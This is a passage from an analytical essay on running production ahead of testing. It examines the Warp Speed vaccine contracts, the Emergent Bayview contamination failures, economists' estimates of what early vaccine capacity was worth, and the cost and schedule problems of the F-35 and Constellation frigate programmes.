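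The government responded by changing the order in which suppliers served their customers. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, officials can give a contract a priority rating. A supplier that cannot meet all its delivery dates must then fill the rated order before any unrated one. By December 2020 officials had rated 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies. They also rated their own contracts with all six companies, including Pfizer. One company told GAO that this had given it priority access to filters, bags and lipids, the fats that enclose the mRNA in a vaccine.

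A priority rating puts one buyer's order first without increasing the supply of filters, so other buyers have to wait, and these could include the makers of other life-saving medicines. One vaccine company reported that its suppliers had complained that the orders disrupted production and made it harder to use their plants efficiently. The defence department's record of lessons from the programme warns that the law is "not a miracle solution". Ratings also help less when several urgent projects need the same item, so officials listed the critical supplies that all six vaccines had in common.

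To avoid these delays in the next pandemic, Slaoui proposed a permanent network of plants that would make a million or two doses of a vaccine against one likely threat, store them, and move on to the next. If a different disease then broke out, the staff would at least be trained and the equipment working. He thought keeping idle factories in reserve would fail, because they would have no trained staff and nobody would have validated them by showing that they make the product reliably. He doubted that any profit-making company would run the network he proposed.

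### The plant in Baltimore

The most serious production failure happened at Bayview, a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions, which made vaccines for other companies. Emergent was in a network of manufacturers that worked with BARDA, the government's biomedical research agency. On 24 May 2020 Emergent won a $628 million federal contract to support production of both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines.

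*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, traced what went wrong. Congressional staff wrote it for two Democratic chairs, who had a political interest in criticising a Trump administration contract. But the staff relied heavily on internal emails and took their dose counts from AstraZeneca and Janssen's parent, Johnson & Johnson.

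There had been many warnings. On 1 April 2020 BARDA found "substantial evidence" that Bayview was breaking the quality rules for making medicines. The FDA inspected the plant that month and found that employees lacked training for their jobs and that the layout did not adequately prevent contamination. In June AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson audited the plant and found more weaknesses, and the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote privately that he had been warning senior executives about quality "for a few years". In July the company nevertheless signed contracts worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca. It started commercial production of the AstraZeneca vaccine later that month, before correcting all the faults.

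That summer Emergent told the government that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience. In October and November it lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbes. AstraZeneca sent teams, who blamed poor cleaning among other things. They found one worker without a hairnet and another sitting on the floor. An Emergent manager complained of rubbish piling up outside the production rooms. Johnson & Johnson was worried about mould and inexperience, but its executives agreed on 19 November to go ahead. In December Johnson & Johnson lost about 30 million doses to contamination and equipment failure.

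Making two vaccines in one plant also risked cross-contamination. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson discovered that a February batch of its vaccine contained material from AstraZeneca's. A Johnson & Johnson representative told congressional staff that Emergent's workers had not been decontaminating or disposing of waste properly.

Emergent had also concealed a possible problem from the FDA. In February, about an hour before inspectors toured the plant, employees removed the bright yellow tags that marked two containers of Janssen vaccine as suspect. They put the tags back that evening. An outside consultant concluded that they had removed the tags to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention.

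In April 2021 the government ended production of AstraZeneca's vaccine at Bayview and paused production of Janssen's. Emergent resumed work in August and made 15 more batches of Janssen vaccine over the next six months. Six failed during or after production. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis revealed in an August 2022 press release that the other nine were also unusable, so nobody received any doses made after the restart.

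| Vaccine made at Bayview | Outcome | Approximate doses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | Released by the FDA | 180m |
| Before the pause | Lost to quality failures | 240m |
| Before the pause | Expired in quarantine | 60m |
| After the restart | Rejected or abandoned by early 2022 | 90m |
| After the restart | Found unusable by August 2022 | 135m |

Emergent therefore lost about 525 million doses, or three-quarters of what it made. This count includes the doses that would have come from batches Emergent abandoned part-way through. Before the congressional investigation, the company and officials had disclosed a loss of only 85 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*.

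The financial damage was modest. Emergent had received $330 million from the government by November 2021, when officials cancelled the contract and saved the remaining $320 million. AstraZeneca had paid more than $21 million for spoiled batches, and Johnson & Johnson spent more than $11 million dealing with the contamination. The federal payments come to little more than 1 per cent of what the government committed to the six vaccine companies. The loss of 525 million doses mattered more, since that is over half of what the United States had received from all manufacturers by April 2023. Americans could get Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines instead, as the portfolio's designers had intended, but people in poorer countries, where vaccine was still scarce, had fewer alternatives.

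Much of the failure came from haste. Officials recommended Emergent to both vaccine companies after seeing the first bad inspections, and production began before the plant was ready. Emergent's weak record was not unusual. Reuters found that fewer than 20 per cent of the companies with federal contracts for Covid-19 products were experienced manufacturers whose American plants had a clean FDA record over the previous two years, as Rappler reported. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, admitted that the agency had assumed too much from Emergent's experience and had shown the company some leniency.

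But Emergent's quality problems began before the pandemic and continued after the most urgent period had passed. European regulators audited Bayview in early 2022, after Emergent had had months to fix the problems, and concluded that contamination was still not under control.

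## What the months gained on vaccines were worth

By October 2020 the American government had put roughly $8 billion at risk on vaccines that might have failed. Whether this was a good bet depends on how much it was worth to have a vaccine a month sooner. Athey, Castillo and colleagues, a group of economists, worked on that question throughout the pandemic, and they explain their reasoning with a simple example in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (2022).

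Suppose a pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month in deaths, illness and lost output, and would last two years without a vaccine. The harm ends once 70 per cent of people are vaccinated. After the vaccine passes its trials, the manufacturer needs three months to build factories and another 21 months to make enough doses. If it builds the factories during the trials instead, everyone gets the vaccine three months sooner, and the world avoids $3 trillion of harm.

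The $1 trillion a month is a rounded guess. The International Monetary Fund had estimated lost output at about $500 billion a month, and the economists doubled this to allow for damage to health and education. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that a well-known estimate of the total harm to the United States would imply $3.5 trillion a month worldwide if other countries suffered in proportion.

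More capacity also saves time, because doubling it halves the time needed to make the same number of doses. In the example, this cuts the rollout from 21 months to 10.5. People at the back of the queue gain the most. If the queue is a year long, someone one month into it gets the vaccine two weeks sooner, and the last person gets it six months sooner.

Each doubling of capacity gains less than the one before, however. Factories built during the trials already avoid $17 trillion of the $24 trillion of harm. Larger factories can reduce only the remaining $7 trillion, which is the harm people suffer while they wait over the 21 months. (It would be greater if countries did not vaccinate the most vulnerable first.) Doubling capacity avoids half of that $7 trillion, or $3.5 trillion, and doubling it again would avoid another $1.75 trillion.

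A more detailed model gives similar results. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues valued capacity for 3 billion courses a year at $17.4 trillion. A course is all the doses one person needs, usually two. The third billion accounted for $2.4 trillion of that, and a fourth would have added $1.4 trillion. The agreement with the simple example is weak evidence, since both calculations start from the same $1 trillion a month.

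### What early capacity gained

In *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), Ahuja, Athey and colleagues estimated the gains for individual countries. For the United States, they assumed that AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna would together supply 37.5 million courses a month from January 2021, in line with their contracts. They compared this with two alternatives. In one, the companies build nothing until their vaccines are approved, and the same supply starts in April. In the other, the country has as much early capacity from these three companies as the economists' model recommended in August 2020.

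| | Early capacity, courses a year | Gain over no early capacity | 70 per cent vaccinated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, none | 0 | – | October 2021 |
| US, actual | 0.45bn | $390bn | July 2021 |
| US, recommended | 1.05bn | $557bn | March 2021 |
| World, none | 0 | – | September 2022 |
| World, actual | 3.75bn | $1,606bn | June 2022 |
| World, recommended | 7.12bn | $2,749bn | October 2021 |

The actual capacity saved three months, so by these figures each month was worth $130 billion to the United States and $535 billion to the world. The economists reached these figures by adding lost output to the value of the lives lost. They assumed 200,000 deaths a month worldwide and ten lost years per death, and valued a whole American life at $7 million and lives elsewhere in proportion to income. They halved the total because they expected better treatments and other measures to remove half the harm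 before vaccines arrived, an expectation they later called too optimistic. Without the halving, the world figure would be just over $1 trillion a month.

The possible gain was $390 billion and the possible loss was $8 billion. Under the general rule for overlaps, the government should therefore have gone ahead even if the chance of success had been only one in fifty.

The case for spending more is weaker. The recommended capacity would have been worth another $167 billion to the United States. At the economists' assumed price of $20 per annual course, the full American portfolio would have cost about $73 billion, which is $55 billion more than the $18 billion of contracts that Operation Warp Speed had announced. The extra spending would therefore have returned about $3 for each dollar, compared with more than $20 for the actual programme. It would still have been worthwhile on these figures,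 but would only have about broken even if the gain was a third as large as the economists thought.

### Why 27 candidates

At a lower price of $10 per annual course, the best American portfolio in the model had 27 candidates, whereas Operation Warp Speed backed six. The size of the model's portfolio depends first on the candidates' odds of success. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that a candidate could fail at any of four levels. They gave a 90 per cent chance that any Covid-19 vaccine could work, 80 per cent that a familiar platform would, 80 per cent that a subcategory such as the adenovirus vaccines would, and 50 per cent that an individual candidate already in phase 3 would. Multiplying these gives 28.8 per cent, the best odds of any candidate. They lowered the platform's chance to 60 per cent for mRNA, which no approved vaccine had used, so the leading mRNA candidates had odds of 21.6 per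 cent.

The number also depends on how likely candidates are to fail together. The economists' computer program built the portfolio by repeatedly adding whichever candidate most increased the chance of at least one success. It started with an inactivated-virus vaccine and an adenovirus vaccine. It then added an mRNA vaccine, even though a second inactivated-virus vaccine was more likely to succeed on its own, because both inactivated-virus vaccines would fail if their shared platform did.

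The best five candidates gave a 71 per cent chance of at least one success, and the best 15 gave 86 per cent. If failures had been independent, those 15 would have given 97 per cent. No portfolio could exceed 90 per cent, because there was a one-in-ten chance that no vaccine would work. The fifteenth candidate raised the chance of success by only half a percentage point, but with a success valued at $390 billion, that increase was still worth about $2 billion.

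The factories for the 27 candidates would together have had capacity for 462 million courses a month, though not every factory would have been large enough to supply the whole country. The economists expected only 98 million of those monthly courses to come from successful vaccines. The total cost would have been $55.5 billion, about the same as they estimated for five candidates with full-sized factories.

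Backing many candidates at full size is much harder to justify. Athey and colleagues calculated that going from five full-sized candidates to 15 would cost another $124 billion and raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points, which would be worthwhile if a three-month gain were worth at least $825 billion. They thought it was, because they valued the gain at $1.6 trillion, but that figure matches the estimate for the whole world. Their example was a US programme, and the gain to the United States was $390 billion. At that value, 15 full-sized candidates would have been too many for the country to pay for alone.

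The best number also changes a great deal with the assumptions, especially the price of capacity:

| Assumption for the United States | Candidates | Capacity, million courses a month |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: $10 per annual course, three months saved | 27 | 462 |
| Capacity costs $20 | 18 | 304 |
| Capacity costs $40 | 12 | 187 |
| Six months saved | 30 | 476 |
| Candidates half as likely to fail through faults of their own | 25 | 337 |
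| More failures shared within a subcategory, same overall odds | 30 | 407 |
| Half the baseline budget | 18 | 231 |

Higher odds of success mainly reduce the capacity needed and hardly change the number of candidates. When candidates in the same subcategory are more likely to fail together, the best portfolio is more varied. Halving the budget, to about $28 billion, would have kept more than 90 per cent of the net benefit, so the case for funding 27 candidates rather than 18 was not strong.

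### Why companies would not build enough

Governments paid between $4 and $60 for a course of vaccine. Athey and colleagues compared these prices with a social value of about $6,200 for the capacity to make one course a year. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because that capacity would produce nearly two courses before 70 per cent of the world was vaccinated, and because the $6,200 is an average that includes the first and most valuable doses. For capacity added by doubling the total, Athey and colleagues put the value at $870 per annual course, which is still more than 14 times the highest price.

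A higher price would not by itself have sped up delivery. A company with a contract for a billion courses at $40 each earns $40 billion whether it delivers them in a month or a year, and delivering in a month takes 12 times as much capacity. Deadlines help only if the penalties for missing them are large. AstraZeneca delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it had promised the European Union by the deadline. The EU sought €10 per dose for every day of delay, but the judge relaxed the deadlines and capped the penalty at €10 per dose in total.

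The economists therefore wanted governments to pay for factories as well as doses. A buyer who orders doses may merely push other customers down the queue. If the buyer pays for a new factory, the factory can supply other countries once the buyer has enough.

Ahuja and colleagues also preferred push funding to pull funding. They imagine two companies that can each build a factory for 100 million doses at a cost of $400 million. One has a 20 per cent chance of success and the other 5 per cent. With push funding, the government pays $800 million for both factories. With pull funding, the first company needs a price of $20 a dose to break even, and the second needs $80. If officials cannot tell which company is which, they must offer both $80, and the expected cost rises to $2 billion.

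Push funding has its own weakness, because a company that risks none of its own money has little reason to control costs or abandon a hopeless project. Ahuja and colleagues suggested that governments pay 85 per cent of the cost of capacity in advance and add a bonus for doses delivered early. Operation Warp Speed came close to the suggested advance funding for five of its six companies, but the economists found little in the contracts to reward speed.

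Governments could also have stretched existing capacity by giving smaller doses. In simulations that Athey and colleagues cite, half doses that were 80 per cent as effective as full ones prevented a third more deaths, because more people got them sooner. A trial to check this would have cost tens of millions of dollars at most.

### Testing the estimates

The three-month delay is probably too short. Ahuja and colleagues called it a very ambitious timetable for a company that waits for approval, and Castillo and colleagues put the usual delay at six months or more. Building early saves the time needed to build or the time until approval, whichever is shorter. The first large manufacturing contracts came about six and a half months before the first authorisation, so they could have saved at most about six months. At $130 billion a month, that would be worth $780 billion.

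On the other hand, the $390 billion is the value of all early capacity, including what Pfizer built at its own risk. Suppose Pfizer had supplied its third of the courses from January without government help, while the other two companies started in April. If harm falls in proportion to vaccinations, the other companies' early capacity accounts for about $240 billion of the gain. Their share would be smaller if Pfizer's first doses went to the most vulnerable. Pfizer is only a partial guide to what companies would have done on their own, because it had a government order and could afford to lose its investment.

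More vaccines worked than the model predicted. The United States eventually authorised four of the programme's six and Europe authorised a fifth, although the model gave each at most a 28.8 per cent chance of success. But Ahuja and colleagues counted a vaccine as a success only if its makers could also produce it quickly on a large scale. By that standard, Pfizer and Moderna clearly succeeded in the United States, and AstraZeneca did abroad. At the best odds in the model, six candidates would produce 1.7 successes on average, so three is not very surprising. The successes may also have been linked, since all six vaccines used the same spike protein. If officials had good reason to expect these six to work, they were right to back fewer candidates, but they should have built more capacity for each.

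Supply limits are a more serious problem for the estimates. Ahuja and colleagues reported that many experts thought the world could add only a limited amount of capacity in time. They calculated that if supply had been that tight and every country had followed the economists' advice, the price would have risen to about $40 per annual course. At that price, the best American portfolio has 12 candidates. If supply had expanded easily, the price would have been about $10, the same as in the 27-candidate portfolio.

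In the United States, early production was close to what the model assumed. It assumed the country would receive 37.5 million courses in January 2021, and by the end of that month Pfizer and Moderna had released enough doses for about 32 million. The world estimate is much less reliable because it assumes capacity for 3.75 billion courses a year from January, whereas Castillo and colleagues reported that factories were producing at an annual rate of only 0.5 to 0.7 billion in January and February.

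The economists also assumed that people would take the vaccine as soon as it was available. In their model, 70 per cent of all Americans are vaccinated by July 2021. *Estimating the impact of vaccination on reducing COVID-19 burden* (Sah, Vilches and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 69.7 per cent of eligible Americans were fully vaccinated by 31 March 2022. Since the government expected to have enough vaccine for every adult by the end of May 2021, more factories could have helped Americans only in the first few months. The slow uptake casts most doubt on the extra $167 billion, because more capacity could not have completed the campaign in March if many people were still unwilling. It matters less for the $390 billion, much of which comes from vaccinating willing and vulnerable people sooner.

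Harm also continued past 70 per cent, the point at which it stops in the model, because new variants kept infecting vaccinated people. Finishing the campaign a month sooner therefore saved less than a full month of harm.

The economists were also evaluating their own advice. Before Operation Warp Speed began, Athey and several colleagues had publicly urged the United States to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates. Some of the group later advised on the design of COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply*, Alex Tabarrok wrote that he felt "pretty good about the work we did to encourage Operation Warp Speed". The team published its code and conceded that it might have recommended too much. But the three papers come from that one team and share many assumptions, so independent estimates are a better check.

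### Later estimates

Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison for the United States in *The Value of Medical Innovation in the Fight Against COVID-19*. They set the year from April 2021 against the second half of 2020, before vaccines were widely available. They valued the lives saved at $372 billion and the additional output at $933 billion, which together come to about $109 billion a month, not far from the earlier team's $130 billion.

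The agreement is partly luck. Philipson and colleagues credit vaccines and treatments with the whole rise in output, although the economy would probably have recovered somewhat without them. Their estimate of about 100,000 lives saved is probably too low, because more dangerous or infectious variants were spreading in the second year. They cite two other estimates of deaths prevented, 235,000 and 2.3 million, for slightly different periods.

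Global estimates differ just as widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) used a model of infections to estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in a year. *The Impact of the Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign on All-Cause Mortality* (Agrawal, Sood and Whaley, 2023) compared actual deaths in countries that started vaccinating at different times. It found 2.4 million fewer deaths, a benefit worth $6.5 trillion, over a campaign that reached 2 billion people in its first eight months. The studies cover different periods and countries, and their methods also differ. Watson's model assumed that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines. They would probably have been more cautious, which would have meant fewer deaths than the model estimates but more economic damage.

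The most recent global estimate uses the same infection model. In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) estimate that the vaccines cost $79.4 billion to develop, make and deliver, and produced benefits worth between $6.43 trillion and $64.3 trillion. The range is wide largely because they valued health in two different ways. The lower figure comes to about $536 billion a month, almost the same as the earlier team's $535 billion, even though it leaves out the gains from lifting restrictions.

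These studies measure what vaccines achieved rather than the value of having them sooner. MSH's *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for Vaccines on COVID-19* (2024) estimates that having vaccines ready within 100 days would have prevented 8.33 million more deaths and saved $14.35 trillion. Pfizer's vaccine took 336 days, so vaccines would have arrived nearly eight months sooner, a gain worth more than $1.8 trillion a month. The paper shares several authors with Watson's study, which gave the higher estimate of deaths prevented.

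*Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* finds that vaccines saved about 58,000 people over 60 in Brazil in the first seven months of the campaign, and that an earlier start would have saved another 47,000.

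## The F-35 fighter and the Constellation frigate: production before testing was done

Vaccine makers who filled vials before their trials ended risked having to throw the doses away, whereas a government that buys fighter aircraft before testing ends mainly risks having to repair them. Tests seldom show that a modern fighter is useless, but they reveal many faults, and mechanics then have to correct the serious ones on every aircraft already delivered. In the formula for overlaps, the chance of success *p* is high and most of the risk comes from *R*, the cost of rework.

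The largest example is the F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions for the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy, and for allied countries. The Pentagon started the programme in 2001 and production in 2006, but testers did not fly the last simulated missions of the main operational test until September 2023. Full-rate production is meant to follow proof that a design performs well and is reliable, and officials did not approve it until March 2024. By that May the programme had delivered more than 990 jets, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024).

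### Why the Pentagon bought early

The services were flying several types of ageing aircraft and wanted to replace them soon. Planners also hoped that computer models would reveal most design faults before flight tests began.

Budgets gave officials another reason to hurry. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes how Pentagon managers try to commit money quickly because another programme may get it if they wait. They often justify large early contracts as a way to preserve the defence industry. POGO's *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans?*, an article by a group that campaigns against government waste, adds a political motive. Once the Pentagon has bought many aircraft and created many jobs, Congress finds it much harder to cancel or restructure the programme, even if tests go badly.

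The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many months or how much money it expected to save by overlapping production and testing. Without that figure, nobody could compare the expected savings with the cost of rework. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, called the decision "acquisition malpractice".

### One fault, many aircraft

Suppose a factory delivers one jet a month in its first year, three a month in its second, six in its third and ten from then on. Testers discover that a bracket in the wing cracks. A better bracket costs no more to install on the production line, but replacing the old one in a finished jet (a retrofit) costs $2 million. The bill depends on when the testers find the crack and how long engineers need to design a new bracket and get it onto the line:

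| Fault found at the end of | Jets already delivered | Retrofit bill if the line changes at once | Retrofit bill if the line changes a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 12 | $24m | $96m |
| Year 2 | 48 | $96m | $240m |
| Year 3 | 120 | $240m | $480m |
| Year 4 | 240 | $480m | $720m |

The same crack costs 20 times as much to correct if testers find it after four years instead of one. If the factory had stayed at one jet a month until testing ended after four years, it would have had 48 jets to correct, at a cost of $96 million, but the Air Force would have had 192 fewer jets. The Air Force therefore paid an extra $2 million for each jet it received early, or $20 million if testers found ten such faults at the end. Early production makes sense if having the jet sooner is worth more than the extra cost.

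Some faults tend to appear late whatever the testers do. Durability tests simulate years of flying, so cracks and worn parts may show up only near the end of the tests, when the fleet is largest. Software faults are usually easier to fix, because engineers can copy one correction to every aircraft with a suitable computer.

Two current Navy programmes use milder forms of overlap. The office in charge of a new lightweight torpedo plans to finish the hardware design, then make the first torpedoes while programmers complete the software. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives the office's estimate that this would save two years. The Navy also plans to buy three production models of its MQ-25 refuelling drone before development testing ends in early 2028. GAO still warns of extra costs, but a fault that cost $2 million per drone to correct would cost only $6 million across the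 three.

### The first thousand jets

The F-35 programme did not limit production in this way. Annual deliveries rose from 91 in 2018 to 142 in 2021, and GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) noted that the factory was building more than 125 jets a year before the required testing was complete. Testing was delayed partly because a simulator, needed for battles that testers could not stage with real aircraft, was years late.

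The Pentagon eventually accepted that this was a problem. In 2022 it asked Congress for 61 new jets, down from 85 the year before, partly to avoid costly updates later (Defense One, 2022).

Official estimates of the retrofit bill are surprisingly small. The Pentagon's forecast fell by nearly $1 billion between 2012 and 2014 before starting to rise slowly. Inside Defense reported an increase from $1.69 billion to $1.76 billion in one year. GAO's 2016 figure of $1.8 billion, which POGO cites, included $386 million for faults that nobody had yet found. The United States had bought or contracted for 266 jets by the end of 2017, so the bill came to about $7 million a jet. The Air Force had paid an average of $198 million for each of its first 108 jets, according to POGO.

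POGO thought the true cost must be much higher, and later evidence gives this some support. Lockheed Martin has to ask for permission to deliver a jet that does not fully meet the contract. Since 2018 it has delivered jets with about 40 such departures on average, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Testers and mechanics had found parts that cracked, corroded, came loose or needed replacing before the required 8,000 flight hours. Programme officials blamed most of the departures on the deliberate overlap of development and production.

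By March 2025 Lockheed had requested 830 different departures, and 475 remained open, some after 15 years. Officials told GAO that most carried little risk but could not produce data to support this. The details were scattered across hundreds of documents, and the programme's database did not record what the corrections would cost. The Pentagon therefore still does not know the full cost of its early purchases. In June 2025 the programme asked for more than $283 million to deal with some of the departures and with other defects.

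The F-35 programme also had to decide whether the oldest jets were worth correcting. In 2017 Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who ran the programme, said his office was considering leaving 108 early Air Force jets as they were, because upgrading them would take money from new ones. POGO calculated that these jets had cost $21.4 billion. After POGO's article appeared, the programme office replied that it knew of no plan to leave the jets that way permanently, and that its own analysis favoured upgrading them.

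A much larger group of jets now faces a similar limit. Programme officials told GAO that they have no plan to give future upgrades to aircraft with the older computer system, which includes practically all the jets delivered before July 2024. These jets are not a total loss, since they can fly the missions they were designed for, and any product made for decades has older and newer versions. But because the Pentagon bought so many early, the older version makes up a large part of the fleet.

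### New computers and missing radars

Block 4 is a package of new weapons, sensors and software for the F-35. In 2017 GAO warned that the Pentagon might repeat its mistake by ordering Block 4 jets before their new processor was ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Modernization Program At Risk of Repeating F-35 Acquisition Mistakes, GAO Says*. GAO recommended developing the upgrade in steps and keeping purchases separate from development and testing, and the Pentagon agreed in principle.

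In 2018 the programme planned to deliver 66 new capabilities by 2026, but it now expects to deliver a smaller set by 2031 at the earliest. GAO's 2025 report put the cost growth at over $6 billion, although the two estimates it cites, $10.6 billion originally and $16.5 billion in 2021, differ by $5.9 billion. The 2021 estimate covers more capabilities than the programme now plans to deliver, and officials had not finished an updated estimate when GAO reported.

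Many of the new capabilities need a set of computers and software called Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3. Lockheed Martin planned to deliver the first jets with TR-3 in July 2023. When the system was late, the company kept the production line running at the contracted rate. The processor's design was immature, and the supplier could not make enough processors. GAO reported in 2024 that workers kept the line moving by installing one of eight sets of TR-3 hardware in each jet during assembly, then removing it for use in another. The software was also unstable, and some test pilots had to restart the radar in flight.

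The services refused to accept these jets, so Lockheed parked them. By mid-2024 the programme feared that more than 100 might accumulate at Lockheed's sites, where one accident could damage many at once. That July it began accepting jets that could not fight, and by May 2025 it had taken 174. It withheld about $5 million on each, about $870 million in total, until Lockheed met certain conditions. The services used the jets for training. Lockheed delivered 110 jets in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days.

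Building at full speed therefore achieved very little. Pilots could not use the jets parked without working software, and the services could have received many of them at about the same time if Lockheed had built them more slowly. The programme nevertheless planned no reduction in output until 2032. GAO recommended that the programme first check how many jets Lockheed could deliver on time.

Lockheed redesigned the F-35's nose for a new radar, the APG-85, whose mountings differ from those of the old one. When the new radar was late, the factory could not simply install the old radar in the new noses, according to Chomsky's *AN/APG-85 radar delays complicate F-35 deliveries to U.S. military*. In 2026 the military confirmed that it had accepted at least six Marine Corps jets without radars, according to TWZ's *It’s Official*. The first production batch of the new radar is due in 2028. The Air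 Force denied press reports suggesting that its jets were also arriving without radars (TWZ's *Air Force Now Denies Receiving F-35s Without Radars*).

Unlike General Groves, who started building K-25 with no working barrier to fall back on, the Pentagon already had a working radar. If Lockheed had designed the F-35's nose to take either model, the delay would have left the Marines' jets with the older radar instead of none.

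### How much of the overrun came from overlap

In April 2016 the Pentagon estimated that overlap had cost the original F-35 programme nearly $2 billion. The programme was then about $104 billion over its first estimate, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2017. On these figures, overlap accounts for less than 2 per cent of the overrun. The total has since risen, and in December 2023 the Pentagon expected development and purchases to cost $485 billion, up from $233 billion in 2001, though these sums include inflation.

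GAO gives overlap far more of the blame. It lists high levels of overlap and inadequate knowledge of the design as the major drivers of the programme's rising costs and delays. The two views differ partly because the Pentagon's estimate mainly covers the cost of changing finished jets. It leaves out most of the disruption that late changes cause in a factory, and the cost of faults that officials decide it is too late to correct.

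The engine is an expensive example of such a fault. In 2008 Lockheed Martin discovered that the aircraft's cooling system would need more air from the engine than planned. It asked for a new engine design in 2013, but officials decided that this would cost too much and take too long, because engineers had already completed and verified the existing design. The engine now works harder and wears out sooner, which has added $38 billion to the expected cost of the fleet over its life, about 20 times the official cost of overlap. Overlap is only partly to blame, because production had begun just two years before Lockheed found the problem, and a prompt change would have affected few aircraft.

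Other causes had little to do with early production. The estimate rose by $43 billion in 2023, largely because the Pentagon added to Block 4 and TR-3 became more expensive. In February 2025 the final stage of the production line lacked more than 4,000 parts, only about 40 per cent of them for TR-3. Buying more slowly also costs money. Between 2019 and 2023 the expected cost of purchases rose by $13.4 billion, partly because the Pentagon spread them over more years.

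Early purchases may also have harmed the fleet by taking money from maintenance and spare parts. In June 2026 only one F-35 in four could perform all its missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. Programme officials said the underlying cause was that the services had prioritised buying jets in the programme's early years. They thought fixing this could cost $13.7 billion over five years. This is not a retrofit cost, but it comes from the same decision and is several times the official retrofit bill.

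Retrofits seem to have been a minor part of the overrun. Overlap as a whole seems to have cost considerably more, but nobody has separated the cost of overlap from the effects of poor planning and changing requirements.

### What the early jets were good for

Defenders of early production argue that a factory cannot wait for test results. If orders stop, skilled workers leave and suppliers turn to other customers, and the buyer has to pay to rebuild the workforce later. The Navy used this reasoning when tests of an aircraft jamming pod took longer than expected, and it approved more low-rate production to avoid a gap. GAO accepts that changing the number of F-35s under contract could raise their cost, but it thinks the Pentagon should still consider making the change.

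Allies made a pause even harder. Seven countries helped develop the F-35, and their companies make parts for it. A long halt would have hurt their industries and might have encouraged their governments to buy a different fighter. By 2025 another twelve countries were customers.

The services also needed aircraft to train pilots and mechanics. Daily use also helps reveal faults, and mechanics found some of the F-35's problems during inspections. In 2015 the Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for operations, nine years before full-rate production. But the Pentagon's testers said pilots of this early version would need to avoid enemy threats and rely on support from other aircraft. For several years the services had bought fighters that were mainly useful for training.

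The time gained by early production depends on the alternative. If Lockheed had built only test aircraft until March 2024, the services and their allies would have had almost no F-35s by then. Building 990 at the average rate for 2018 to 2023, about 121 a year, would have taken another eight years. The Pentagon could instead have kept production low until 2018, when engineers finished developing the original set of capabilities, and then expanded it. Lockheed had delivered roughly 260 jets before 2018, about two years' output at the later rate.

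The early overlap probably put the fleet up to two years ahead. On the official retrofit figures, each month gained cost the United States about $75 million, which is not much for a programme of this size. The full cost was higher because some costs were not recorded, and the extra jets were of limited use in combat for much of the time gained. The overlap did not shorten the tests, and the programme completed the last phase of its original development more than a decade late.

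Training pilots and giving suppliers steady work justify some early production, but not running the factory at or near its full rate for years before testing was complete. A few dozen jets would have been enough to start training, and a slow production line would have kept many of the skilled workers.

### A frigate without finished drawings

The Constellation class was meant to be a safer project. In 2017 the US Navy started looking for a new frigate, a small warship, after its previous small ships had disappointed. In 2020 it chose Fincantieri, an Italian shipbuilder with a yard in Marinette, Wisconsin, to build a version of the FREMM, an existing French and Italian design. Most of the ship's combat equipment was already in use on other American ships. The Navy planned to buy 20 frigates for more than $22 billion, with the first due in April 2026.

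Workers began building the first Constellation frigate in August 2022, before the designers had finished. This overlap came a stage earlier than the F-35's main one, which was between production and testing. The equipment in a warship is packed closely together, so moving a pump can mean changing the pipes, cables and supports around it. Builders who start too soon may have to cut out what they have just installed, or stop until the drawings arrive.

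The computer model of the Constellation frigate was still incomplete in October 2023. In May 2024, GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) reported that construction was at a standstill and the ship would be three years late. The Navy had overestimated how ready the design was because it measured progress largely by the number of design documents, with too little attention to their quality. A document could count as progress before the Navy had approved it. The Navy changed the measure in August 2024.

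GAO's advice would still have allowed some overlap. Good shipbuilders complete the overall design before construction begins, then finish the detailed drawings for each large section before building it. They can build one section while engineers draw the details of another. The Navy later tightened its checks on each section but still did not require the detailed design to be complete.

The ship also kept getting heavier. By June 2025 it was at least 759 tonnes, or nearly 13 per cent, over its planned weight, and the first ship was only about 10 per cent complete, according to SAN's *US Constellation-class frigate 759 tons heavier than planned*. A month later the shipbuilder reported an increase of more than 1,100 tonnes. The Navy considered raising the limit on the ship's total weight to 8,400 tonnes, though this would probably have affected its speed and range (Sandboxx's *The Navy may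 never build any Constellation-class frigates*).

By then the Navy had ordered six ships under contract options worth over $3.4 billion, which it exercised before the basic design was complete. In November 2025 it cut the planned class from 20 ships to two and cancelled the four not yet under construction. John Phelan, then Navy Secretary, said the frigate cost 80 per cent as much as a destroyer and had 60 per cent of the capability.

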